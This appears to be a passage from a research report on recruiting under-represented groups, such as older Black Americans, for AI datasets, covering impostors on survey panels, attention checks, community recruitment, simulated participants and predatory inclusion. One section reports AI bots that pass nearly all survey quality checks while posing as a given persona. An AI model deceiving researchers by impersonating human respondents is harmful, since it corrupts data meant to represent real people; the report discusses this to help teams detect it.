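| Aged 18 to 29 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Aged 65 or over | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

False claims to be Black were probably uncommon on these panels. After trap questions, people who said they were Black answered almost as carefully as people who said they were white. The earlier Pew comparison also supports this. The average error on its opt-in samples was 5.8 points for white adults, 7.2 for Black adults and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The extra 1.4 points for Black adults needn't come from false claims, because their error was also a point or two higher than that of most groups on the random-sample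 panels, which impostors can hardly enter.

False claims to be Black could be more common than in the 2024 survey if a team advertised 150 well-paid places for Black contributors, because that survey reserved no places for any group. Question wording also affects the count. Pew asked about Hispanic origin as a yes/no question, which counts anyone who says yes to everything as Hispanic. It asked about race with a list of boxes, and counted people as Black only if they ticked that box alone. A team can use the list format for Hispanic origin too, by including "Hispanic or Latino" among several options, but this affects who counts as white.

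Voter-file matching removed Black respondents 6 percentage points more often than white respondents, and the Black respondents who remained showed a larger order effect than before matching. A team using it to verify its Black contributors would end up with fewer of them and worse answers. Teams can rarely use this check on Prolific, where researchers need special approval to collect names or home addresses.

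### Nine samples compared

Stagnaro and colleagues gave the same survey to 13,053 people from nine sources between June 2022 and November 2023 (*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, 2026). The sources included Lucid, Forthright and MTurk, plus Prolific and Connect, which were each sampled with and without demographic quotas. The researchers scored the validity of answers by participants' attention, effort, honesty, speed and tendency to drop out, and measured representativeness by comparing each sample with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

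Stagnaro and colleagues found that samples with quotas were closer to the population, even on attitudes the quotas didn't cover, but the people in them often gave less valid answers. Lucid and Forthright matched the population most closely. Connect and Prolific had the most valid answers, followed by Forthright, while Lucid and MTurk had the least valid.

Prolific and Connect were in the top tier for quality whether or not they used quotas, so quotas themselves probably don't lower quality. Other differences between the platforms could explain the trade-off. About 70% of the people on Lucid and Forthright answered on phones, compared with under 10% elsewhere. If phones are the cause, a team could improve quality by requiring a computer, but this would exclude people who have only a phone.

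Two attention checks near the start raised the average validity score from 0.771 to 0.822 without noticeably harming representativeness, and the worst samples improved most. Stricter filtering distorted some samples, Lucid's most of all.

The survey also included a standard experiment in which people respond differently to spending on "welfare" and spending on "the poor". The effect appeared in every sample, but its size differed by party, race and age only in the more representative samples. Weighting recovered the average effect even on MTurk, but not the differences between groups.

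This is the study's most worrying result for a demographically targeted dataset, because the team is often paying to capture differences between groups. Some people in the less representative samples may have misreported who they were. Race was also less closely tied to political views in those samples than it should have been. But the participants could also have been truthful and unusual for their groups. Black and white graduates who take surveys every day may think more like each other than like their neighbours.

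Lucid does well here but badly in the studies by Pew and by Cruz and colleagues. Timing may explain part of the difference, since those two surveys came later and fraud on Lucid has been growing. False claims can also outnumber true ones more easily for rare characteristics, such as a postgraduate degree, than for party or sex. Without settling the matter, a team can check its own sample by including a question on which Black and white Americans differ by a known amount in random-sample surveys. If the sample doesn't show that difference, other comparisons by race in the dataset are suspect.

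### Whom the filters remove

Filters also remove honest people, who make up a larger share of those removed when a group contains fewer bogus respondents. Suppose a check removes 80% of bogus respondents and 5% of honest ones. About a quarter of the people it removes are honest if 15% of the group is bogus, but 86% are honest if only 1% of the group is bogus.

On opt-in panels, people who say they are 65 or over look like the second sort of group. Each screen in Pew's test reduced their order effect only from 3 points to 2, so filtering had little to improve. Strict filters on older contributors would mostly remove people the team had worked hard to find. The case for filtering is stronger if the platform doesn't check age and the study openly asks for older people.

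Prescreening flagged people with a high school education or less 13 points more often than college graduates, while trap questions flagged college graduates most, perhaps because impostors claim degrees. Both filters reduced the order effect in the less educated group by about the same amount, from 8 points to 4 after prescreening and 3 after trap questions. So some of the extra people prescreening removed probably would not have harmed the data. They may have failed because they write little or badly, which matters for writing essays but hardly at all for reading sentences aloud.

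Rettig and Blom (2024) studied how a text's length affected whether members of a random-sample panel read it carefully. They concluded that removing inattentive people is likely to bias the sample, and recommended shortening the questions so that people of different abilities will read them. NORC warns that aggressive screening shuts out people with little experience of computers or an unreliable connection. Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that the most common type of attention check was very bad at telling attentive people from inattentive ones. Gordon works for Prolific, which has an interest in the subject.

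Attention checks also don't catch everything. Among the Lucid respondents who passed every check, Cruz and colleagues still found a small false link between education and agreeing, of 0.8 points per step of education. The standard error was about 0.5, so the link could have been zero. Among those who failed every check, it was 3.6 points per step.

Two checks at the start and a few trap questions therefore look like a reasonable minimum. Someone on the team can also read the flagged answers in the scarce cells before discarding them. NORC says that manual review is among the most effective methods but too expensive for large surveys, though a cell of 150 people is small enough to review by hand. The team should also publish the number of people removed from each cell, since a filter that removes 5% of the whole sample may remove 20% of its older Black contributors.

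### Answers written by AI

In Pew's 2024 survey, about 1% of the written answers were probably written by AI. Mercer notes that these had a distinctive style and that subtler ones may have gone undetected, which is almost certainly the case. According to NORC, when Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked active online participants, 34% said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions.

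Most of those people probably didn't think they were cheating, since they wanted help expressing themselves. But this can seriously harm a dataset. NORC reports that AI-written answers are more alike than people's own and tend towards common cultural reference points. If a team recruits older Black contributors for their way of writing and a third of them polish their work with a chatbot, the dataset will contain a good deal of the chatbot's version of their style. Identity checks can't detect this, because the contributors are who they say they are. The harm is smaller for ratings, as long as contributors choose their own ratings.

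Bots are a separate threat. Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks and kept up a consistent persona, according to NORC. Someone could use it to pose as a 70-year-old Black woman and pass a consistency test. NORC also describes fraudsters who start a survey by hand to get past the checks and then let a bot finish it. Trap questions like Pew's, which caught people who weren't reading, are unlikely to catch software that reads every question.

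Defences against AI-generated answers are new. Martherus and colleagues caught AI agents with questions that most people get wrong and a language model gets right, but they expect this to work only until the agents adapt. Claassen and colleagues trained a detector that spotted AI-written answers to one particular question with up to 100% accuracy but did poorly on other questions. General detectors are less reliable, and Liang and colleagues found that they are biased against people who aren't native English speakers. This bias is a reason to be wary of using them on African American English without testing them first. Prolific says it has over 110 checks on response quality and AI misuse, but the number of checks is weak evidence of how well they work.

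NORC advises moving to panels recruited by random sampling, which are much harder for bots and impostors to get into. NORC runs such a panel, but the advice is sound for surveys that need a few answers from each person. It is less practical for a team that needs hours of writing or speech from 150 people in one cell. That team can at least say in its instructions whether contributors may use AI, ask them afterwards whether they did, and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. A third of the people in Zhang's study admitted using AI when asked.

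## Recruiting people whom the platforms miss

A team that can't find enough people from a group on a crowdsourcing platform can pay another company to find them or look for them itself. Hiring a company doesn't always produce the planned sample. In 2025, researchers at Meta hired a data-labelling firm to recruit for Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices among chatbot answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and that two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators were well paid, as noted earlier, but they were still younger and better educated than the researchers had planned.

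### Where Community Alignment fell short

The researchers gave the firm target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The ethnicity targets came from the census or the nearest equivalent, but the others were based on people who already use generative AI, which lowered the number of older people from the start. In the US subset that the researchers later matched to the targets, 18% of annotators were 55 or over, within 5 points of the goal. The goal was therefore at most 23%, although about 38% of US adults are that old.

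The first wave of work, in April and May 2025, missed the targets by so much that the researchers ran a second wave in September and October, aimed at the missing groups. They then chose a subset of annotators in each country that came close to the targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

| Country | All annotators | Aged 55 or over | Matched subset | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 672 | 12.2% | 350 | 18.0% |
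| France | 505 | 7.7% | 225 | 17.3% |
| Italy | 531 | 8.9% | 290 | 16.2% |
| Brazil | 703 | 7.8% | 575 | 8.0% |
| India | 1,192 | 4.2% | 775 | 5.9% |

The full French sample and the French subset each have about 39 people aged 55 or over, and the Italian sample and subset each have about 47. The researchers seem to have kept every older annotator in these two countries and raised their share by leaving out half or more of the younger ones. Even then, the older group was more than 5 points off its target. The US subset has about 63 older annotators and 34 Black ones. If age and race are unrelated in that subset, about six people in it are both older and Black.

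The main difficulty was getting older people to finish the work. The firm could usually invite the right mix of people, but annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the annotation tool that staff had to help them over live video calls, and many finished late or not at all. The tool sounds awkward. Its instructions warned that the page had two scrollbars and that answers could take a few minutes to appear, and everyone had to complete ten practice tasks before the real work began. The researchers call for more accessible tools, but they didn't test whether a simpler one would have kept more older people.

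Ethnicity was hard to define outside the United States and Brazil. France and Italy publish little or no official data on it, so the researchers used immigrant status in France and foreign nationality in Italy. A French citizen born in Paris whose parents came from Senegal therefore counts as a "non immigrant", like someone whose family has lived in Brittany for centuries. In India, the researchers grouped people by two broad language families.

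Education was the hardest characteristic to balance, and the researchers gave up trying to balance it. Only 8% of the US annotators had a secondary education or less, while 77% had completed some form of post-secondary education. Crowdworkers tend to be well educated, but the study's design skewed the sample further in the other four countries. Annotators there rated answers in their own languages, but the instructions were in English, and they had to explain their choices in English so that the firm's staff could check the explanations, which excluded people who spoke no English.

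### Commercial panels

The Meta researchers also used a commercial panel for a separate survey on chatbot answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. The labelling firm had not been able to balance education.

However, the two jobs were very different. YouGov's participants read 20 questions in their own language and picked one of four answers to each. The labelling firm's annotators held a median of 26 conversations with a chatbot, many on topics they had to think of themselves. A panel is probably the better choice for short ratings, but this comparison doesn't show that panel members would stay for several hours of work.

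Panels also fill only the quotas that a team sets. *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* describes a sample of 248 Americans from CloudResearch's panels, with a minimum of 100 Latino participants. The company supplied 103, for $1.75 to $3.11 each, for a survey that most people finished within 20 minutes. The sample's ages ranged from 18 to 83, but only four participants were Black, where a sample matched to the population would have had about 30. The study didn't need a quota for Black participants, but four are too few for anyone who later wants to reuse the data to compare Black and white patients.

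Panels have a clear advantage over crowdsourcing sites for recruiting the oldest people, as the comparison by Cohen and colleagues showed. The main weakness of panels is the bogus respondents that Pew found. A team that uses a panel to recruit a scarce demographic group should expect to spend part of its savings on checking respondents.

### Bringing one's own participants

A team can also recruit people itself and send them to its own task page or to the platform its other participants use. The team then controls who hears about the work, but it has to pay for advertising and screening.

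Recruitment can cost far more for some groups than for others. *Using Mobile Apps to Assess and Treat Depression*, a 2018 trial of phone apps, recruited people across the United States in English and Spanish. Recruitment cost $1.49 per enrolled English speaker and $31 per enrolled Spanish speaker. The researchers spent $7,800 on targeted social media advertising for Spanish speakers, which brought in 86 people, or about $91 each. The ratio does not carry over directly to older Black Americans, most of whom read English and see different advertisements. But finding a scarce contributor can easily cost more than a $20 reward for the task.

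Recruitment speed can also differ between groups. For *Ingroup Favoritism Surrounding COVID-19 Vaccinations in the Hispanic Communities*, researchers advertised on MTurk in Spanish and English in early 2022. They recruited 574 non-Hispanic people in two days but needed seven days to recruit 519 Hispanic people.

*Strategies for Identifying and Recruiting Women at High Risk for Breast Cancer* compares how well different recruitment channels worked. The study needed women at high risk, so most people who responded didn't qualify.

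| Channel | Responses | Eligible | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 724 | 258 | 124 |
| ResearchMatch, an online list of research volunteers | 646 | 73 | 61 |
| Community partners | 46 | 24 | 15 |
| Word of mouth | 31 | 10 | 8 |
| Outreach events | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Paper flyers | 14 | 3 | 1 |

About half of the people who responded through community partners were eligible, compared with about a third from Facebook and a ninth from ResearchMatch. But the partners sent very few. A team that needs 150 people would have to work with many partners or accept the larger share of ineligible respondents that comes with advertising.

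The researchers also turned away 49 people from Facebook who had attempted the eligibility questions more than once. Some had probably made a mistake, but others may have been trying different answers until they got in. A team that advertises openly for older Black contributors should expect repeat attempts too, and it won't have earlier profile answers from a platform to check the new ones against.

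### Community organisations

Researchers who study ageing have long had too few older Black volunteers, so they have tried many ways of recruiting through local organisations, and some have measured the results. *Participation of under-represented communities in an online cognitive ageing platform* (Ellingson, Degnan and colleagues, 2025) reports on MindCrowd, a website where people take two five-minute tests of memory and reaction time. Between June 2022 and December 2023, 49,934 US adults took part, and three-quarters were 50 or over.

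MindCrowd advertised nationwide, with some ads targeting Black, Hispanic and older people. In four regions, around Atlanta, Baltimore, Miami and Tucson, university teams also set up tables at community events, visited senior centres, gave free lectures, and emailed or called people who had joined earlier studies.

Participation was 34.2 per 100,000 adults in these four regions and 17.9 elsewhere. Black people made up 8.4% of participants in the four regions and 2.3% elsewhere. The researchers had chosen the regions partly for their large Black or Hispanic populations, so some of this difference would have appeared without any campaign. But it can't all be due to population, because the four regions had about seven times as many Black participants per 100,000 adults as the rest of the country. For the population mix alone to explain that, Black people would have to be more than 80% of the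 adults in the four regions.

The effect of the campaigns themselves is uncertain. Ellingson and colleagues didn't compare the regions before and after the campaigns, and they couldn't tell which activities worked. The regions all had major universities with established ageing research, and the Atlanta and Baltimore teams could call on people who had volunteered before. Tucson had by far the highest participation, at 149 per 100,000. Student helpers there may have contributed by going to senior centres and helping older people log in, but the university that leads the project is also in Tucson.

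Even in the four regions, 79% of participants were white and more than 80% were women. The campaigns recruited 500 Black participants in a year and a half for a task that takes about ten minutes.

Black participants were more willing than white participants to be contacted again. Nationally, 48% of Black participants left an email address, compared with 44% of white participants, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. In the four regions, about 60% of Black participants left one. This agrees with the Amazon study described earlier, in which Black participants refused no more often than white participants once they had arrived.

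### Invitations to a registry

People who have joined a volunteer list often don't enroll when invited to a study. For *The Community Engaged Digital Alzheimer's Research (CEDAR) Study* (Mindt, Ashford and colleagues, 2023), researchers emailed all 3,738 Black members of the Brain Health Registry, an online list of more than 90,000 volunteers. They sent four invitations written for Black recipients, and 349 people (9.3%) enrolled. Participants received a $25 gift card per study visit, later raised to $50.

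People who recommend "community-engaged" recruitment often mean studies like CEDAR. Nineteen participants joined a board with the study's scientists, met for two hours every quarter, and received $100 per meeting. They advised on rewards, emails, videos and web pages. Their fees came to $7,600 a year, or about $22 per person enrolled. Most funded projects could afford that, although the staff time must have cost far more.

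The 9.3% is no better than the roughly 10% of registry members who usually enrol when invited to other studies. The board's members came from the people who had already enrolled, so they can have had little influence on the invitations, and the result isn't evidence against the board. Mindt and colleagues aimed only to show that the approach was feasible, and left the question of whether it keeps people involved to later work.

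The people who enrolled were older and better educated than those who didn't, and about 85% were women. The email invitation mostly attracted people who were already keen, as 22% of those who enrolled had already completed every task on the registry, compared with 4% of everyone invited.

These two studies allow a rough estimate of what a team could expect. In MindCrowd's four regions, 298 Black participants left an email address. If three-quarters were 50 or over, as in the whole group, that is about 220 people. If 9.3% of them accepted an invitation, the team would have about 20 contributors, after four universities had spent 18 months recruiting. To get the 150 older Black contributors in the earlier example at that rate, a team would need a list of about 1,600 older Black people. Good pay might raise the rate a lot, since CEDAR's gift cards were modest, but neither study tested this.

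### What the reviews of ageing research recommend

The most useful overview is a June 2026 review by Vazquez, Park and colleagues, in *Best practices for improving representation among under-represented subgroups in longitudinal studies*. From 23 articles published since 2020, they draw five strategies:

1. Build lasting relationships with community organisations, and involve their members in the research.
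2. Remove practical obstacles, for example by paying for transport or childcare, and use several recruitment channels.
3. Hire staff who share the participants' language or background.
4. Give the study a recognisable name and explain it well, both online and in person.
5. Share participants and digital systems with other studies.

The review concludes that no single strategy is enough. It doesn't combine the articles' results into one estimate, because the studies differed too much, so a team with money for only one strategy can't tell from the list which to choose.

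*Evaluating evidence-based recruitment strategies for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*, a review from March 2026, includes eight studies that recruited for registries with several methods at once. Three of them reported that community engagement was the most effective. One Wisconsin registry raised its African American participation by 400%. *A Protocol for the Inclusion of Minoritized Persons in Alzheimer Disease Research* reports a 268% rise in monthly enrolment of under-represented groups into a long-running US study of Alzheimer's disease. Of the 1,289 people who passed an initial screening, 91 enrolled, 86 of them from those groups. A small starting number makes a large percentage rise easier to achieve, and with no comparison group, some of the rise might have happened anyway.

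The obvious partners for recruiting older Black adults are the places where they already meet. Barnes, whose work appears in *Examining the Role of Community Engagement*, recruited through churches, subsidised housing for older people, retirement communities, social service centres, and Black fraternities and sororities, whose members often stay involved for life.

Recruiting through organisations has a statistical cost, because people in the same church tend to be alike. Survey researchers allow for this with the formula

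effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number from each organisation, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between organisations. If *ρ* is 0.05, 150 people from five churches, 30 from each, give about as much information as 61 people recruited separately. The same number from 30 organisations, five from each, give as much as 125. Many small partners therefore give better data, though a few enthusiastic ones are easier to manage.

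### Universities with ties to the group

Google instead collected Black speech through a partnership with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C. In *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023), who works at Google, explains that the company couldn't rely on recordings from its own products because many Black users have learned to drop African American English when they talk to a device, so the recordings rarely contain natural speech. Google had also used outside vendors to collect speech from under-represented groups, but some of them knew little about the speakers' culture.

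Google provided money, user research and recording systems, and received a licence to use the data commercially. Howard recruited the speakers, managed the vendors, and owns the dataset and its licensing. The project team held events in several cities with Black panellists who lived and worked there. The panels discussed Black culture and AI, and audience members could ask awkward questions about privacy. At the end, the team invited them to sign up for three weeks of recording.

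The project, Elevate Black Voices, collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Black America Web (2025) covered Howard University's announcement of the release on 27 June 2025, about 21 months after Google announced the partnership. Lucretia Williams, who led the work, spent much of two years on it, according to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025). By contrast, small studies on Prolific fill within hours.

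The announcement gives the hours of speech and the states covered, but not the number of speakers, their ages or the cost. The speech evidence showed that the number of speakers matters more than the hours. Without the ages, nobody outside the project can tell whether the dataset helps with speakers over 80.

Access to the dataset is also limited. Howard opened it first to researchers and institutions at historically Black colleges and universities, and said it would consider others later. The website of HCAI, the Howard research group behind the dataset, also describes these institutions as having first access. In October 2026, Hill reported in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices* that the two partners were using the data to improve speech recognition. A small company with no tie to either may therefore still have to collect its own recordings.

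The interviewer probably affects how people speak in a recording. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only 48 of the more than 220 interviews in the public Corpus of Regional African American Language. In those 48, the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. The others were excluded because speakers may shift towards standard English with a stranger or with an interviewer who isn't Black. A team that pays people to talk to an unfamiliar interviewer, or to a machine, could fill its quota of Black speakers and still collect little African American English.

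Universities have also led this work outside the United States. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, drew on a project led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. With support from the Gates Foundation, the project aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 African languages.

### What carries over to paid data work

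People whose parents had dementia have a reason to join an Alzheimer's study, and in CEDAR, people with a family history of the disease were more likely to enrol. Few people have a comparable reason to rate chatbot answers. Money can partly replace that motivation, but a team can't expect good pay to make personal contact unnecessary. The Hmong project in the June 2026 review, which interviews older refugees in Wisconsin, pays $50 an hour and still relies on interviewers from the participants' own clans and dialect groups.

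Practical help carries over most directly. Tucson's students and Community Alignment's staff did much the same job, but the students' help was planned, while the staff added video calls because people were getting stuck. If a helper costs $25 an hour and each older contributor needs two hours of help, 150 contributors add $7,500 to the budget. That belongs in the cost per person when the team divides its money among groups. Testing the tool with five or six people over 70 before launch would cost much less and might reduce the help needed.

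Building trust with 30 local organisations also takes about as long for a dataset of 500 ratings as for one of 50,000, so a single small project will rarely find it worthwhile. This is a good reason to share participants between studies, the fifth strategy on the list. A university or a group of developers could keep a contact list of older Black contributors who have agreed to hear about new work, and each project would pay a share of the cost. But the people on the contact list would take part repeatedly, and could come to resemble the practised survey-takers on Prolific.

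For a team that needs short ratings, I would start with a panel, set a quota for every cell, and check carefully for impostors. For natural speech or many hours of writing, the evidence favours working with a local partner, and the team should allow at least a year.

### Simulated participants

The cheapest substitute for recruiting people whom the platforms miss is to use simulated participants, by telling a language model to answer as a member of a given group. A team could collect a thousand answers from a simulated 70-year-old Black woman within hours, for very little money.

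Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested how well language models can stand in for members of demographic groups. They recruited 3,200 people on Prolific, at $12 an hour, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. The nine questions asked, among other things, what it is like to belong to the group, what people thought about immigration or chatbots in therapy, and whether a message was toxic. Participants wrote free-text answers, some as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered as members of each group, with 100 answers per group from each model.

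This design can show whether a model's portrayal of a blind person sounds more like blind people or like sighted people imagining them. Wang and colleagues call the second outcome misportrayal. They expected it because online text rarely states who wrote it. Text that mentions blind people may well come from a sighted writer, and a model learns from both blind and sighted writers.

For the question about what life is like, the researchers made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to answers from members of the group in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result per identity, although the six measures overlap, so the comparisons aren't independent. One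 explanation for the result for white people is that white Americans seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that does mention it comes from others. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

Black people and baby boomers (aged 59 to 77 in the study) were not among the identities that the models misportrayed most consistently. Misportrayal also did not appear in the rating tasks, where answers differed little by group among both people and simulated participants. So the study gives a team less reason to worry about misportrayal when collecting toxicity ratings than when collecting personal accounts. Telling the model to answer as someone with a typically Black name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of as "a Black man" often brought its answers closer to what Black participants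 wrote, but differences remained.

The other problem is flattening, meaning that a model's answers vary less than those of real members of the group. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so it tends to repeat the typical answer. Making the model's choice of words more random reduced the problem but did not remove it. Flattening may be the more serious problem for ratings. The 21 community members who judged reclaimed slurs in the study described earlier hardly agreed with one another, and a simulated panel whose members agreed would hide that disagreement.

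Generating more simulated answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to what the group thinks, just as recruiting more people from one group can't make up for leaving out another.

### The case for simulation, and newer models

Other researchers have used language models to reproduce the results of human studies. Wang and colleagues don't dispute this, but they note that such work has mostly used multiple-choice questions and compared population averages, while they looked at free text, individuals, and questions on which groups differ. A demographically targeted dataset is usually closer to what Wang and colleagues studied. They accept simulation for pilot studies, for material that would distress people, and when a human study would be too expensive.

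The models Wang and colleagues used are more than three years old. Current models are far more capable, and a better model could imitate a group more accurately. But Wang and colleagues' argument is about training on text that doesn't identify who wrote it, and they exclude models trained in other ways, such as on data that links each text to its writer's identity. Demographically targeted datasets contain that link, so recruiting real people may eventually help improve simulated ones.

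*Cultivating Pluralism* offers some evidence on flattening in models up to early 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Meta team gave 21 models everyday requests, such as for travel advice, without asking them to play anyone. The models' English answers covered the values of only 41% of people's preference scores in the YouGov survey. When the researchers drew four answers from a model separately, at least one reflected traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, only 15% of the time. When they asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%. Another language model judged the answers and made some mistakes, but the increase is too large for those mistakes to explain.

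So the models could produce a much wider range of answers than they gave by default, which weakens the idea that flattening can't be fixed. But that range doesn't show how common each preference is within a group. A model can write both a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. To learn how many older Black Americans would prefer each, a team still has to ask them.

A team can use the two together. A model rates every text as it thinks a group would, members of the group rate a random selection, and the team corrects the model's average:

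estimate = average model rating + average of (human rating − model rating)

The second average uses only the texts that people rated. If the model's ratings cover a very large set of texts, the standard error is about S_d / √n, where *n* is the number of texts people rated and S_d is the spread of the differences between human and model ratings. If human ratings have a spread of 1 and the differences have a spread of 0.8, 100 human ratings combined with the model's give about the same precision as 156 human ratings alone. If the model tracks the group badly and the differences have a spread of 1.2, the combination is only as precise as 69 human ratings alone, and the team would do better to ignore the model. The team can find out how well the model tracks the group only by collecting ratings from its members, and those ratings are reliable only if the raters are reasonably typical of the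 group.

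## The case for and against leaving out hard-to-recruit groups

A team that has priced panels, advertising and local partners may still decide that one group costs too much to recruit. Defenders of that choice mostly cite statistics and money, while critics focus on the people left out. Inclusion itself is also open to objection, since a team can recruit a group on terms that leave its members worse off.

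### What a narrower dataset buys

For a fixed number of participants, having fewer, larger cells makes differences between them easier to detect. Suppose a team has 600 places and wants to detect a gap of 0.4 points between two cells, on a rating scale with a standard deviation of 1. With four cells of 150 people, it would get a significant result about 93% of the time. With the 84 cells of the finer quotas described earlier, each cell would have about seven people, and the team would get a significant result about 10% of the time.

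That argument works against having 84 cells, but it is weak against adding a fifth and sixth. Suppose the four cells are Black and other contributors in two age bands, and the team adds a third band for people over 65. It then has six cells of 100, and its chance of detecting the gap between two cells falls from 93% to 81%. The overall comparison between Black and other contributors is unaffected because each side still has 300 people. Teams usually leave out the two new cells because they are too expensive to fill.

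Recruiting more groups can also mean rating fewer items. If a team can afford 6,000 ratings and wants ten per reply from every cell, four cells allow 150 chatbot replies and six cells allow only 100. But the team doesn't need every group to rate every reply. All six cells could rate a core of 50 replies, which takes 3,000 ratings, and the remaining 3,000 could cover another 600 replies with five ratings each. The team could then use the core to see where groups differ and the rest to see how the chatbot behaves across many topics.

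Fair pay reduces the number of people and items a team can afford, but doubling pay doesn't double the margin of error. For a half-hour task with a budget of $10,000 and a platform fee of 43%, a team can pay 1,748 people at Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour, or 874 at $16. The margin of error for the whole sample rises from 2.3 percentage points to 3.3. For a group that shrinks from 150 people to 75, it rises from 8 points to 11. That loss of precision matters, but the team can still describe the group, which it couldn't do if it left the group out.

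Unpaid time may also reduce what workers earn per hour below Prolific's $8 minimum. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced annotation, cites a report that crowdworkers spend 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as looking for tasks, for every hour of paid work. At that rate, $8 an hour becomes $6.15, which is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The report isn't specific to Prolific, where people may spend less time searching.

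### Who goes missing

The groups that are hardest to recruit are often the ones that models serve worst, plausibly because people who seldom write or speak online supply little training data and also seldom join crowdsourcing platforms. But models may serve some hard-to-recruit groups well. Speech recognisers make more errors for Black speakers and people with dementia, while they seem to work about as well for healthy speakers in their sixties as for younger ones. A team can't tell whether a model serves a group badly until it tests the model with people from that group.

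A small sample can be enough to detect a large failure. By the formula given earlier for speech, detecting a 20-point gap in word error rate, about the size of the dementia gap, takes nine speakers per group if the spread among speakers is 15 points, and 35 if it is 30 points. So a team that can't afford to recruit 150 people from a group could recruit 20 or 30 to check for serious failures. This works less well for ratings, where differences between groups are usually small, and the team shouldn't report an average for the group from so few people.

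Díaz and colleagues advise teams to choose annotators according to the dataset's purpose and later uses, "rather than what is convenient, efficient, or scalable". No team with a budget could follow this literally, but it is still sensible for a team to list the groups that the purpose calls for before looking at the platform's filters and recording which groups have to be left out.

Omissions also pass from one dataset to the next. Jakobsen and colleagues, for instance, split their age groups partly to match earlier work. Other researchers have tested new methods on the POPQUORN and DICES ratings and could study only the groups already in them. Free data are attractive, but researchers who reuse a dataset with nobody over 65 can't report results for that age group.

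*An Investigation of Experiences Engaging the Margins in Data-Centric Innovation* (Thompson, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) provides a little evidence about how teams look for data, from a survey of 261 technologists and researchers. Respondents who collected data to develop technology were more likely to avoid paying for it, but the association was weak (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Those under 35 blamed a lack of resources, such as money and data sources, for their difficulty in finding diverse data. I wouldn't rely on the details, because all but about a dozen respondents were people of colour, and the paper reports one overall result on these barriers as significant with a *p*-value of 0.83.

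Choices that are reasonable for each team can leave a group out of a whole field's datasets. For example, if 100 teams each built a dataset and could afford to recruit only nine of ten groups, dropping one at random would leave each group missing from about ten datasets and present in the other 90. If every team instead dropped the group that was hardest to recruit, that group would be missing from all 100. Teams that use the same platforms and have similar budgets are much closer to the second case.

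Dataset teams also share ideas about what makes a good annotator. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, narrowing 30,897 papers to 3,043 by keyword and then to 346 by reading. They argue that teams mostly judge annotators by past accuracy, speed and agreement with others, as if people were interchangeable, and that many datasets reduce identity to two genders or a few coarse racial labels. A rule that favours fast workers who agree with the majority will tend to remove older people and minorities from many datasets at once.

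The review groups papers by theme and, for these points, doesn't include a count of how many teams do each thing. About three-quarters of the 346 papers come from CHI, CSCW and FAccT, conferences that specialise in how people use technology and in its social effects. Critics of current practice are probably common there, so the review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how widespread they are.

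A single dataset can matter a great deal to a missing group, even though one team can't fix a field. Suppose 100 datasets each have 150 contributors, all under 65. Another 150 people under 65 would raise the total from 15,000 to 15,150, while 150 people over 65 would give researchers their first evidence about that group. This argument is strongest for public datasets. A company collecting data for its own product has less reason to care what others already hold, unless its users include the people everyone else left out.

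### When inclusion does harm

In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that the staffing agency Randstad had sent temporary workers to collect face scans for Google, which wanted its Pixel 4 phone to unlock reliably for people with darker skin. Workers told the newspaper that they had orders to look for darker-skinned people, including homeless people in Atlanta, and that they paid participants with $5 gift cards. Some said managers had encouraged them to rush people through the consent form or to present the scan as a game. Google said it wanted the feature to work fairly for everyone, and it suspended the project.

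The scans could have met every demographic quota and made the phone work better for Black users, and the dataset would still have been inequitable, because it put the risk on people who were poorly placed to refuse. Díaz and colleagues call this danger "predatory inclusion", a term sociologists had already used for deals, such as student loans, that gave Black families an opportunity on terms that cancelled much of its benefit.

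Sloane, Moss and colleagues point out in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022) that machine learning already depends on enormous numbers of participants, many of them badly paid or unaware that they are helping. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and object when organisations present work or consultation as justice. An annotator who picks the better of two chatbot replies, for example, has one vote among thousands and no say in what the chatbot is for or who profits from it.

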